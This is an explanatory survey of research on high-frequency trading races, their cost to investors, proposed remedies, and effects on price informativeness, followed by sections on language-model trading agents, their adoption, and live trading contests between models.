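Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified races using the failed orders and cancellations of the traders who lost them. An exchange replies to every message it receives, including a cancellation that arrives after the trade has happened and an "immediate or cancel" order that arrives when nothing is left to buy. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get all of these messages from the London Stock Exchange for the FTSE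 350, an index of the 350 largest companies listed there, for August 17 to October 16, 2015. After dropping one day with damaged data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages.

They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second trader to have been reacting to the first. The cutoff was usually around 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), because the exchange typically took about 150 to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to respond.

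The average share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message arrived first but lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races in an average share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume. Coincidence can't explain the number of races. If messages arrived at random, two would fall within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the order book only three or four times a day.

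Some races don't fit the story of the five firms. The average race was worth only about half a tick, or £2 (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). In about a fifth of races, the winner was losing money one second later, so firms often race on signals that turn out to be wrong. In about another 12%, the best price had just moved in a way that suggests the firms were racing for an attractive new order rather than reacting to outside news.

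### Who wins the races and who loses money

Six firms won 82% of races and also accounted for 87% of losing attempts. The theory predicts this, since firms of similar speed should take turns winning and slower firms should hardly ever win. Aquilina and colleagues divided the six into four that mostly traded against others' quotes and two that also quoted a lot themselves.

| Group (FTSE 100 races) | Races won | Share of race volume as the trader who hit a quote | Share of race volume as the trader who posted it |
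|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms that mostly hit quotes | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two firms that did both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | about 20% | about 20% | 58% |

Slower traders posted most of the quotes at stake in the races. They rarely tried to cancel, probably because by the time they knew a quote was out of date, somebody had already traded against it. Their presence is consistent with the theory. In the example, a slow market maker would lose every race but still break even at the same 1-cent half-spread, collecting 9 cents from investors and losing 9 cents to fast firms.

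The most direct evidence that races make quoting expensive is the realised half-spread, the part of the spread that market makers keep. Market makers kept about 0.2 basis points outside races and lost about 1.8 in races. Even the six fastest firms lost nearly as much as everyone else when a rival traded against their quotes.

### How large the tax is

Race profits came to about £132,000 a day. Dividing them by the value of all trading outside races gives a tax of 0.53 basis points, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues say ordinary households needn't worry about this when saving for retirement. But a fund that trades £1 billion of shares pays about £53,000.

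It is also a noticeable part of the cost of trading, because the average effective half-spread was only a little over 3 basis points. If makers no longer had these losses and passed on the whole saving, investors' trading costs would fall by about 17%. Races account for a larger share of the spread, about a third, when measured by price impact, which doesn't subtract the half-spread that the winner pays. In the example, the price moves 10 cents but the winner makes only 9.

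The 17% depends heavily on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race. It falls to 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds. The short limit leaves out firms that were racing with slightly older equipment, and the long one includes traders who may have been reacting to each other. Whatever the limit, the method misses any race in which the losers could see they were too late and sent nothing.

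The researchers estimated a worldwide figure by applying London's rate for all trading, 0.42 basis points, to the value of shares traded on exchanges around the world in 2018. This gave $4.8 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate assumes that latency arbitrage profits are the same fraction of trading value in New York or Shenzhen as they were in London in the autumn of 2015. That may well be wrong, because a stock that trades on many exchanges gives firms more stale quotes to race for. The volume figures also include some opening and closing auctions, where this kind of race doesn't happen, and leave out trading on private electronic venues, where it can. The estimate doesn't cover futures, bonds or currencies. Within the London sample, daily race profits rose and fell closely with trading volume, which supports applying the rate to other days in London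 but is only weak evidence that it holds in other countries.

The $5 billion is what race winners make before they pay for computers, connections and staff. Adding the industry's spending on speed to it would be double counting, because in the theory that spending comes out of the $5 billion.

### Rain between Chicago and New York

The London study uses a model to estimate, from race profits, the spreads investors would pay without races. Bad weather provides a more direct test. Index futures trade near Chicago and shares trade in data centres near New York. Microwave towers carry prices between the two about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable, but in 2011 and 2012 only a small group of firms could use them. When heavy rain or snow disrupts the microwave links, those firms must use the cable like everyone else.

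Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, combined 15-minute records from 83 weather stations along the route with trading data for exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Many of these funds track the same indexes as the Chicago futures. In wet weather New York prices reacted to the futures 2 milliseconds later, exactly the microwave links' speed advantage. Adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. Rain might also affect traders' moods, but the results held when the researchers used only rain in Ohio, which all the networks cross and where few financial firms have offices.

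In the winter of 2012–13 one microwave company began selling the latest prices from both cities to any subscriber. Adverse selection, trading costs and volatility fell again, although this time the slower traders had sped up and nobody had slowed down. The published version, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), adds that the gains from trade increased. One such change is weaker evidence than hundreds of rain showers, but both results suggest that unequal speed makes trading more expensive. Neither result tests the claim that equally fast firms also tax investors, for which the London races are better evidence.

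Unlike the microwave links, the automatic quotes introduced in New York in 2003 reduced trading costs. They helped traders keep their own prices up to date, whereas the microwave links mostly helped traders act on other people's prices. Shkilko and Sokolov contrast their findings with Swedish research in which market makers were the main buyers of faster connections and liquidity improved. The effect of more speed on investors seems to depend on whether its main buyers are market makers or traders who trade against their prices.

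### What happens when more fast firms enter

In the five-firm example, adding racers leaves the spread unchanged. Real firms also compete by posting better quotes, so new entrants could reduce it. Brogaard and Garriott found that entrants did reduce spreads on Canada's Alpha exchange, but most of the benefit came early. After a third fast firm started trading a share, further entrants had no statistically reliable effect on fast firms' quoted spreads and mainly took business from fast firms already there. Existing firms quoted more aggressively when the newcomers acted as market makers, and became worse at trading ahead of price changes when the newcomers tried to forecast prices and trade first.

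Breckenfelder (2019), in a European Central Bank working paper on Swedish shares, found that when fast traders competed with each other in a share, they did more speculative trading, liquidity worsened and short-term volatility rose.

Both findings could be right. Alpha was a new exchange that needed firms to post quotes, so newcomers could earn money by offering better prices. On an established exchange with plenty of quotes, a newcomer may find it easier to chase the same brief opportunities as everyone else. *Correlated High-Frequency Trading* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2015) found that fast firms follow a few common strategies and that several firms compete in each. The total number of fast firms is therefore a poor guide to how well they serve investors. Even the six London firms competed hard for stale quotes, and that competition makes the race expensive, though tacit collusion may be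 a risk elsewhere.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at a single price. In the example, the four rivals who want the share at $100.01 would be in the same auction, where arriving first would not help them. They would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise to about $100.10. The quoting firm would lose nothing even if it failed to cancel. A few microseconds would matter only when news arrived just before the end of a batch.

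Taiwan provides the best real-world evidence, although its stock exchange made the opposite change, switching from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), it had been the only major market to use such auctions throughout the day.

In a March 2021 draft of *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) reported that adverse selection and trading costs rose after the switch and that displayed liquidity fell. In a more cautious draft that November, they still find much more adverse selection, but say that other trading costs fell and offset some of the increase. Trading volume also rose, which they attribute mainly to latency arbitrage.

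Citadel Securities, a large market maker, reads the same event very differently. Its *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports more volume, narrower spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading. The firm makes its money in continuous markets, so it has a financial interest in the result. The comparison is also difficult because Taiwan switched to continuous trading during the market panic at the start of the pandemic, which may have affected Hong Kong differently.

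The evidence from Taiwan therefore supports the claim that continuous trading exposes quotes to more adverse selection, but it doesn't settle whether investors pay more overall. Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, fifty times longer than the tenth of a second that Budish and his co-authors had in mind. Some of the gains from the switch, such as not having to wait, would have been very small if the auctions had already been that frequent.

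Trading costs were also lower with batch auctions in simulations and laboratory experiments. But Ravi Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, notes that such auctions "have not caught on" and suggests that academic research may be missing something about real markets. Exchanges may be reluctant to adopt them because they sell fast data and space for servers next to their own, both of which would be worth less if microseconds didn't matter. An exchange that switched alone might also lose orders to continuous markets.

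### Speed bumps

A smaller change is a speed bump, a brief delay that the exchange imposes on some messages. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update orders whose prices follow the wider market. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that trade against a quote, while letting cancellations through at once. Under that rule, the quoting firm in the example would win all five races and could charge investors less.

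But makers can also use this delay to avoid ordinary investors. When a pension fund buys on several exchanges at once, makers on the delayed exchange might see its purchases elsewhere and cancel their offers before its order reaches them. Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced such a delay in 2015. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that it protected makers on Alpha but made trading more expensive across the Canadian market. The American regulator, the SEC, rejected a similar plan from Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020.

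### The race in 2025 and 2026

Since the London sample, the winning margins have shrunk from microseconds to nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the exchange's network gives a message its place in the queue when the first few bytes arrive. This allows what traders call speculative triggering, in which a firm starts sending an order before it knows whether it wants to trade, then completes or abandons it once the news comes in.

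Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that some rivals went further and flooded Eurex with malformed data so that they always had a message under way. Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report, puts the advantage at about 3.2 nanoseconds and says Mosaic believes rivals made hundreds of millions of dollars. Mosaic's estimates have varied, and in Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the firm claims the practice cost other traders €75 million. Eurex calls the allegations baseless, and a German court dismissed Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the facts.

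Eurex nevertheless announced that from April 20, 2026 it would count every packet of data a firm sends, including malformed ones, towards its limit of 30,000 a second. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expected this to end the practice Mosaic complained about, while Eurex said it was only clarifying existing limits. Whoever is right about the rules, no investor benefits from a price that is correct three nanoseconds sooner, so the money firms spend on winning this race is a good example of the waste critics describe.

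American exchanges have also found such practices hard to regulate. In January 2026 Cboe tried to adopt a rule against disruptive trading through a procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. Global Trading reports that the SEC suspended the rule in March after a trade group for trading firms objected. The law firm Katten points out in *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule* that the rule would have imposed many new obligations without public comment.

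The SEC may make a bigger change. In 2026 it proposed dropping the rule that stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that an SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. The rule gives brokers a reason to connect to even the smallest exchanges, and every exchange is another place where a quote can go stale. If some small exchanges closed, there would be fewer races. But without the rule, investors would lose a protection against getting a worse price than the best one on display.

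## The case that fast trading leaves less information in prices

Some critics think fast trading discourages investors from researching what companies are worth. If fast traders take part of the profit from that research, investors will do less of it, and prices will contain less information even if they react to news faster than before.

Suppose a fund spends $400,000 on research and learns that a share trading at $50 is worth $52. It wants 500,000 shares. One large order would push the price up at once, so the fund buys a few hundred shares at a time over two days. The price still drifts up, and the fund pays $51 on average. It gains $500,000 on the shares, or $100,000 after paying for the research.

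Now suppose fast traders notice the steady buying on the first afternoon and start buying too. The fund's average price rises to $51.30 and its gain falls to $350,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the research. The price reaches $52 sooner, so the fast traders have made it more accurate. But next time the fund skips the research, and the price stays at $50 until the company publishes its results.

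This argument applies the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox to a market in which fast traders take part of the researcher's reward, and Joseph Stiglitz himself made it in 2014. Regulators call the practice order anticipation. It differs from illegal front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order, because the fast trader infers from public data that a large order is under way.

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) describes a model by Yang and Zhu that adds to Kyle's market a trader who gets a rough signal of what the insider did in one round and trades the same way in the next. If the signal is accurate enough, the insider adds some random trades as a disguise, so the price reveals less. When information costs money, the insider also buys less of it.

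### How fast traders respond to large orders

Until 2014, Sweden's main exchange published which firms were behind each trade, so researchers can see what fast traders do while a fund is trading. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, combined these data with the records of four large institutional investors from 2011 to early 2013 to reconstruct 5,136 orders. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took a little over four hours to fill, in 156 separate trades.

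For roughly the first seven hours of an order, ten large fast-trading firms as a group traded against the fund, selling when it bought, as market makers would. If the order lasted longer, they switched to buying alongside the fund and bought far more than they had sold. Van Kervel and Menkveld also looked at periods when market conditions were similar but none of the four investors was trading. The early selling appeared in those periods too, but the later buying did not, so the later buying seems to be a response to the order.

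The funds' share of trading volume dropped by about half after the fast traders changed direction, which suggests that the funds noticed. When fast traders' buying alongside an order was one standard deviation heavier, the order cost the fund $4,480 more, or about 0.2% of an average order, while the fast traders' gross profit rose by only $850. Some of the $4,480 may reflect the fund's own information, because fast traders mostly joined the best-informed orders, and those prices would probably have moved a long way without them.

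Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also point out that human brokers could do the same thing more easily, because they saw their customers' orders directly, and that it may be less common now. Investors as a whole may not lose. Fast firms might accept losses early in an order so that they can spot large orders, and small investors would then trade more cheaply at the expense of large investors.

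Canada's message fee of April 2012 provides better evidence on causes, because it discouraged fast firms from constantly changing their quotes while a large order was under way. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) covers about 1.2 million institutional trades from before and after the change. Fast traders' messages fell by about 20%, and the price impact of large trades fell by about 15%. The price impact fell by about 28% for the institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable, and who were therefore probably the best informed. Wider spreads added about 3 basis points to the cost of each trade, which made small institutional trades more expensive, but those above about $2 million became cheaper overall.

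This helps explain why studies of institutions' costs have conflicting results. Boehmer and colleagues found that algorithmic trading reduces these costs on average, and the average Canadian institution did pay more after the fee. But an average is a poor measure of costs for the few funds with valuable information, whose profits pay for research.

Fast traders can hurt these funds without trying to detect their orders. A market maker who has sold shares to a fund wants to buy them back, and while the fund is still buying, the two compete for the same shares. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of fast traders' competition with large orders to this ordinary management of their holdings, and the other third to back-running, which means trading on what the order reveals.

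### What prices reveal before an earnings report

Higher costs for informed funds matter for prices only if the funds respond by doing less research. Nobody can observe all of that research, so Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked at how much of the news in a company's earnings report was already in its share price. He called his measure the price jump ratio. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, give its definition as

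price jump ratio = (return from day −1 to day +2) / (return from day −21 to day +2)

Day 0 is the day of the report, and only trading days count, so the longer period begins about a month earlier. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $110 over that period. If $6 of the rise comes around the announcement, the ratio is 0.6, and investors had worked out 40% of the news in advance. If $8 does, the ratio is 0.8, and they had worked out only 20%. The ratio means little when the total move is close to zero, as when a share gains $5 before the report and loses $5 after it.

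Weller's sample had 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares in one quarter). He found that prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, and that the loss began up to a month before the report. If we read this as a reduction in the early part of the price move, a 10% loss would raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.64. That change is much smaller than the one in the example, but it applies to a typical difference in algorithmic trading between shares.

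Algorithms might simply be more active in shares that few people research. To address this, Weller used the fact that American share prices move in steps of at least one cent. As Yan (2019) explains in *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading*, if two companies each become 0.02% more valuable, quotes for a $100 share should rise by two cents, but quotes for a $10 share needn't change. Algorithms therefore have more to do in expensive shares. The number of shares a company divides itself into is largely arbitrary, so Weller used the earlier share price to isolate differences in algorithmic trading that had nothing to do with research.

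This method works only if the price of a single share affects research in no other way, which is open to doubt. A one-cent price step is a larger fraction of a cheap share's price, so it also changes what human investors pay to trade. Many cheap shares belong to companies that have recently done badly.

Weller's measures of algorithmic trading are indirect as well. He used the share of volume in trades of fewer than 100 shares, the number of orders and cancellations per trade, and the average trade size. Slower algorithms also affect these measures, so his result may not apply to high-frequency trading in particular. An earlier draft of the study gives a hint about which algorithms are responsible. According to *Market Microstructure* (2015), a conference summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, the loss of information came mainly from shares in which algorithms traded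 against quotes more often than they posted them.

### An experiment with bigger price steps

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of algorithms choosing which shares to trade. In October 2016 the SEC raised the tick from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen small and medium-sized companies and left more than a thousand similar companies at one cent. With a bigger tick, traders need to update quotes less often, and outbidding the trader at the front of the queue costs five cents instead of one. Lee and Watts found that the usual signs of algorithmic trading fell by about 11%.

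Price moves in these shares before earnings reports became better predictors of whether the results would beat expectations. Jump ratios fell, and more people looked up the companies' filings on the SEC's website. Lee and Watts found that, once the reports were out, prices adjusted no more slowly than before. But Ye, Zheng and Zhu, in *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, cite a study by Albuquerque and colleagues in which the affected shares took longer to react to news.

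The experiment measured the effects of a bigger tick, and only indirectly those of algorithms. Spreads widened by about 24 basis points, and more shares were waiting at each price. Research increased even though wider spreads should discourage it by making it more expensive to trade on the results. But the extra shares on offer may have helped funds with large orders, whatever the algorithms were doing. The companies were also all worth $3 billion or less, while fast traders are most active in the shares of large companies.

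### Forecasts, analysts and the longer term

A quarterly report would have revealed its news within weeks anyway. Gider and colleagues measured how well share prices predict companies' cash flows and investment further ahead, over the next one to five years. They compared 13 exchanges where high-frequency trading began at different times between 2003 and 2009 with five Asian exchanges where taxes, fees or trading rules kept it out.

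Prices became worse at predicting cash flows after fast trading began. The decline was at least half a standard deviation for forecasts two or more years ahead, and about 0.7 standard deviations at five years. It was larger for big companies, where fast traders are more active, and for young and growing companies, which are harder to value. Mutual funds also traded less actively and held portfolios closer to the market, as you would expect if they were doing less research on individual companies.

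These effects are large, but the dates when fast traders arrived at each exchange are uncertain. Nobody recorded them, so Gider and colleagues used dates that other researchers had inferred from jumps in order cancellations and falls in trade size. They argue that the growth of exchange-traded funds doesn't explain the results. But with only 18 markets, it is hard to rule out explanations based on other differences in how New York and Frankfurt changed in those years compared with Seoul and Shanghai.

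Bilinski, Karamanou and colleagues (2021), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Analyst Research Production?*, found that analysts published 10.7% to 19.9% fewer earnings forecasts and recommendations on the 25% of American shares with the most algorithmic trading than on the 25% with the least. In the tick experiment, analysts published more on companies whose shares had the bigger tick. The effect of algorithmic trading was almost twice as strong before earnings reports as after, which fits Weller's finding.

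Their explanation doesn't require anyone to detect a fund's orders. Prices reflected a new analyst recommendation almost immediately in shares with a lot of algorithmic trading, and at least half an hour later in shares with little. An investor who can no longer profit from reading a recommendation has less reason to pay for one, so quick reactions to research may reduce the amount of research.

### Whether managers learn less from share prices

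Less informative prices could also lead companies to make worse investments. Suppose a steelmaker is planning a new mill and its share price falls because several investors have separately noticed that carmakers are ordering less steel. The managers may learn from the fall and delay the mill. If nobody had done that research, the managers would have learned nothing new from the price. Economists test for this by measuring how strongly a company's investment follows its share price.

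Ye and colleagues tested this with the tick experiment. Investment by companies with the bigger tick became 58% more sensitive to their share prices, mainly at companies where algorithmic trading fell the most. The effect came from companies that already had enough cash and credit, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the bigger tick made it easier to raise money. But 58% is a surprisingly large response to an 11% fall in the signs of algorithmic trading, which suggests that the bigger tick also affected investment in other ways. Ye and colleagues warn against applying the figure to large companies, whose managers may have less to learn from the market.

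Yan reached a similar conclusion with Weller's method. Heavier algorithmic trading made companies' investment less sensitive to their share prices, and their profitability and sales growth were weaker afterwards. But Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev found the opposite overall in *Algorithmic trading and investment-to-price sensitivity* (2022), with algorithmic trading encouraging research and helping managers learn from share prices. Their later paper, *The good and evil of algos*, separated two kinds of algorithm. Those that supply liquidity made investment more sensitive to prices and improved companies' performance, while those that trade against other people's quotes had the opposite effects.

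That division agrees with the early version of Weller's study, and it makes sense, because cheaper trading lets investors keep more of what their research earns. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian firms that made informed trades more expensive were market makers, and in Sweden one group of firms supplied liquidity to a fund in the morning and competed with it by the evening. So we don't know whether algorithmic trading as a whole helps or harms managers. There is better evidence of harm from traders who exploit other people's orders.

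### How prices can be faster and less informative

This is consistent with Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan's finding that fast traders correct pricing errors, because their study covered the next few seconds and Weller's covered the month before a report. The share that goes from $100 to $110 could trade in either of two hypothetical markets, a slow one with a lot of research or a fast one with less.

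| Time | Price in the slow market | Price in the fast market |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the report | $100 | $100 |
| Just before the announcement | $104 | $102 |
| One second after | $105 | $110 |
| One hour after | $110 | $110 |
| Price jump ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A researcher who studies the hour after the announcement would prefer the fast market, where nobody sells for $105 a share that the news has made worth $110. But in the slow market, someone who sells just before the announcement gets $2 more, and a manager deciding on an investment that week learns more from the price. Most investors don't trade in the first hour after an earnings report, so the fast market's smaller error, which lasts for weeks, could easily cost them more in total.

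The defenders' evidence on trading costs also looks less clear-cut. New York's automatic quotes narrowed spreads mainly by lowering price impact, which can fall because market makers withdraw stale quotes sooner or because fewer traders have private information. Ye and colleagues report that two other research teams found price impact rose more in the shares with the bigger tick during the tick experiment. Both teams took this as a sign that traders had more reason to gather private information. If so, some of the higher trading cost came from better research.

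## What language-model trading agents are and how widely they trade

Fast traders mostly react to numbers, such as the latest futures price. News articles and company reports are harder for a conventional program to use, because people report the same fact in many different words. Large language models can read such text, so investors can now automate decisions that used to need a human reader.

In a language-model trading agent, the model sees the news and what the investor already owns, and it chooses what to buy or sell and how much, even if a person then has to approve the order. Investors can also use a language model without letting it make the decision. For example, when a company raises its profit forecast, an investor might ask a chatbot what this means and then decide to buy the shares. A fund might instead have a model score every headline from −1 for terrible news to 1 for excellent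 news, and have a conventional program buy whenever the score is above 0.5, so that a fixed rule makes the decision.

### How an agent makes a decision

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents on past American share prices. After every fifth trading day, a program writes the model a prompt containing the state of the market, the account's cash and holdings, and recent price changes and up to three headlines for each of 56 large companies. Many models reason in writing before they answer, but the software acts only on the final list of orders, which must follow a fixed format. If the list is empty, the agent keeps its current holdings.

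Suppose the account is worth $100,000, including $2,000 in a share that closed at $50, and the model orders the agent to raise this holding to 8% of the account. The software works out that it needs to buy $6,000 more. It also enforces fixed limits that stop the agent from holding more than ten stocks, betting on falling prices, or buying more than 1% of a share's average daily volume. The order goes through when the market opens the next morning. If the share opens at $51, the agent pays about $51.13, because the simulation adds a cost of 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price change, and then a little more for price impact. An agent with real money works much the same way, except that the software sends the order to a broker or an exchange.

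Some systems divide the work among several agents. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which "analyst" agents pass their findings to a researcher, then to a trader, and finally to a risk manager. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) reports on a multi-agent system that traded without human intervention from April 8 to September 10, 2026, in a $100,000 practice account with live prices. The system called its language models about 16 times per trading day, which cost less than $5 a day, an amount many private investors could afford.

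The software around the model affects trades at least as much as the model does. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared several agent designs in live markets and found that results depended more on the design than on the model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give an example from a service they run in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their software showed agents the three assets that had risen most, and the agents opened positions in the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as in the fourth, which was not shown.

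Prompts do not always control how much risk an agent takes. Barton and colleagues told agents to calculate how far the price would have to move before the exchange forcibly closed their position, but doing the calculation did not change the size of the positions they took. A simple rule worked better in Wang's tests. When the prompt told one model to keep 30% of the account in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of the account it held in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons.

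### Too slow for the speed race

A conventional fast-trading program follows rules that its programmers tested in advance, and it responds to the same data in the same way each time. Other programs use reinforcement learning. They try different actions and repeat the ones that made money, and they don't need to understand any text. A language model has learned from a large amount of text before its first trade, and it usually doesn't change when a trade loses money. The categories can overlap, since researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to trade.

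A-Team Insight, an industry blog, describes how one firm can use three kinds of system together. Fast, predictable programs carry out trades and quote prices, learning programs adjust the fast programs' settings, and language models advise the people in charge.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) introduced a simulated market to test how language models cope with fast trading. According to *Exstill* (2026), a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision. The fastest traders in the London study needed about 29 microseconds to respond, so even the model's quickest decisions took more than 24,000 times as long. The model's trading results improved when it answered sooner, even when its answers were somewhat worse.

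Larger models that reason before answering can take much longer. *Exstill* proposes a new chip that could cut the time for some answers to tens of milliseconds, but that is still about a thousand times slower than the London traders. A more practical option is to leave routine decisions to a fast program and use a slower model for the difficult cases, as *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests. A language model can also write or adjust a fast program's code in advance, when a few seconds don't matter.

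Most agents therefore work at a human pace. Wang's agents traded once a week, and one of the services that Barton and colleagues studied prompted its agents for a decision about every five minutes. Agents like these compete more directly with analysts and fund managers than with the firms in the London races.

### Who uses them

Large investors use language models widely but rarely let them trade alone. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that, of 131 asset managers surveyed in February 2026, 55% used AI in at least one investment process, but only 5% gave it full or partial authority over recommendations or trades. That is six or seven firms, and even fewer may have language-model trading agents, because the question covered all kinds of AI and included recommendations. In November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains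 Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI.

Hedge funds seem to use these systems mostly for research. Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that its AlphaGPT system generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg article from May, reports that quantitative funds use language models to parse news but the industry still wants a person involved when real money is at stake. Exceptions include Intelligent Alpha, a small firm whose fund relies on language models to choose investments.

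Much less is public about proprietary trading firms, which include most fast traders. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes testing language models on the firm's intern exam and on a mock assessment for traders six months into the job. These tests show that Optiver is interested in language models, but not that it uses them to trade.

Surveys can also count older kinds of automation as agents. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026) reports that the investment manager Aberdeen has let some orders go through without a human trader since 2023, mainly small trades and trades for index-tracking funds. Aberdeen has separately built agents to help its staff with analysis. Counting both as "AI trading" would make agents look far more common than they are.

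According to the consultancy BCG (2026), 12% to 15% of private investors use generative AI to help with investment decisions. Most of them are probably only asking for advice. Janus Henderson's *Investor Survey* (2026) of 1,000 well-off Americans found little confidence in investment advice from AI.

The best records of private investors handing control to agents come from cryptocurrency markets. In February and March 2026, users of the service DX Terminal Pro put real money into 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent. Barton and colleagues, who work for the company behind the service, report that the agents made 7.5 million decisions in three weeks. About 4% of these led to an action such as a trade, and total trading came to roughly $20 million, which is tiny by stock market standards. There is no good count of people who have connected agents to ordinary brokerage accounts, though the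 practice account described above shows that it is technically possible.

### Will agents soon trade on their own?

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reports that many professional traders expect to stay in work for a while because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people matter in their business. Relationships matter more in some markets than others. A trader who wants to sell a large block of bonds may have to phone dealers and persuade one to take it, while an order for 120 shares of a large company needs no phone call. Traders have an obvious interest in whether agents replace them, but financial institutions seem to share their caution. WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* describes a consensus among institutions that fully autonomous behaviour is "nowhere near production-ready".

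Supporters tend to make a more modest case than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes a system of roughly 50 agents for deciding how to divide money between broad types of investment. The argument is that agents can analyse far more investments, risks and possible portfolios than a human team has time for. This doesn't rule out having a person approve the trades.

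Others expect agents to replace people. One executive quoted in *AI could shrink trader roles* asks whether firms might prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders. The head of the data company Nansen expects trading through agents to be the norm in cryptocurrency markets by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). This is more plausible for crypto than for pension funds, because crypto users already trade through software around the clock and mostly risk their own money.

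### Contests between models

Since late 2025, several organisations have let language models trade against each other in live markets. The best known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Ross's *Zero alpha* explains that in the first season, each model received its current positions and market data every three minutes and answered with a decision to buy, sell or hold. The models traded crypto futures and could take positions worth up to 20 times their money. The next season used tokens that track American technology shares, and each of eight models traded under four sets of instructions. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a similar contest in Hong Kong with currencies, a share index and precious metals. The Alpha Arena figures in the table come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and from ThinkAdvisor.

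| Contest | Duration | Starting capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 17 days from October 18, 2025 | $10,000 for each of 6 models | Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%; the other four lost 31% to 63% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | About two weeks from November 20, 2025 | $10,000 for each of 32 entries | 6 entries made money; all 32 together lost about a third |
| Agentic Trader, Hong Kong | Six weeks from April 2026 | $100,000 for each of 10 models | From a gain of 9.9% (Qwen) to a loss of 15.1% (DeepSeek) |

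ThinkAdvisor also cites a tally by the blog Flat Circle of 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model was profitable in only two. On DX Terminal Pro, 16% of accounts ended with a profit. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concludes that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet". He adds that models need sophisticated supporting software to have a chance, which his company plans to sell. As of late November 2026, Alpha Arena's second full season had not started.

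These contests are too short to show which models have skill. A very good trader might beat the market by 10% a year on average, with luck typically adding or subtracting another 10% in any one year. Over 17 days, skill would add about 0.5%, while luck would typically add or subtract about 2.2%. The effect of skill would take four years to become twice as large as the typical effect of luck. Heavy borrowing, as in Alpha Arena, makes both effects larger but doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

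A language model can also give different answers to the same input. Wang ran the same models on the same days, changing only the random seed that affects how a model chooses its words. Two runs of one model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of only 8.7 points between the best and worst models in the 2026 test. A live contest can't be repeated to average out this variation, because each trading day happens once.

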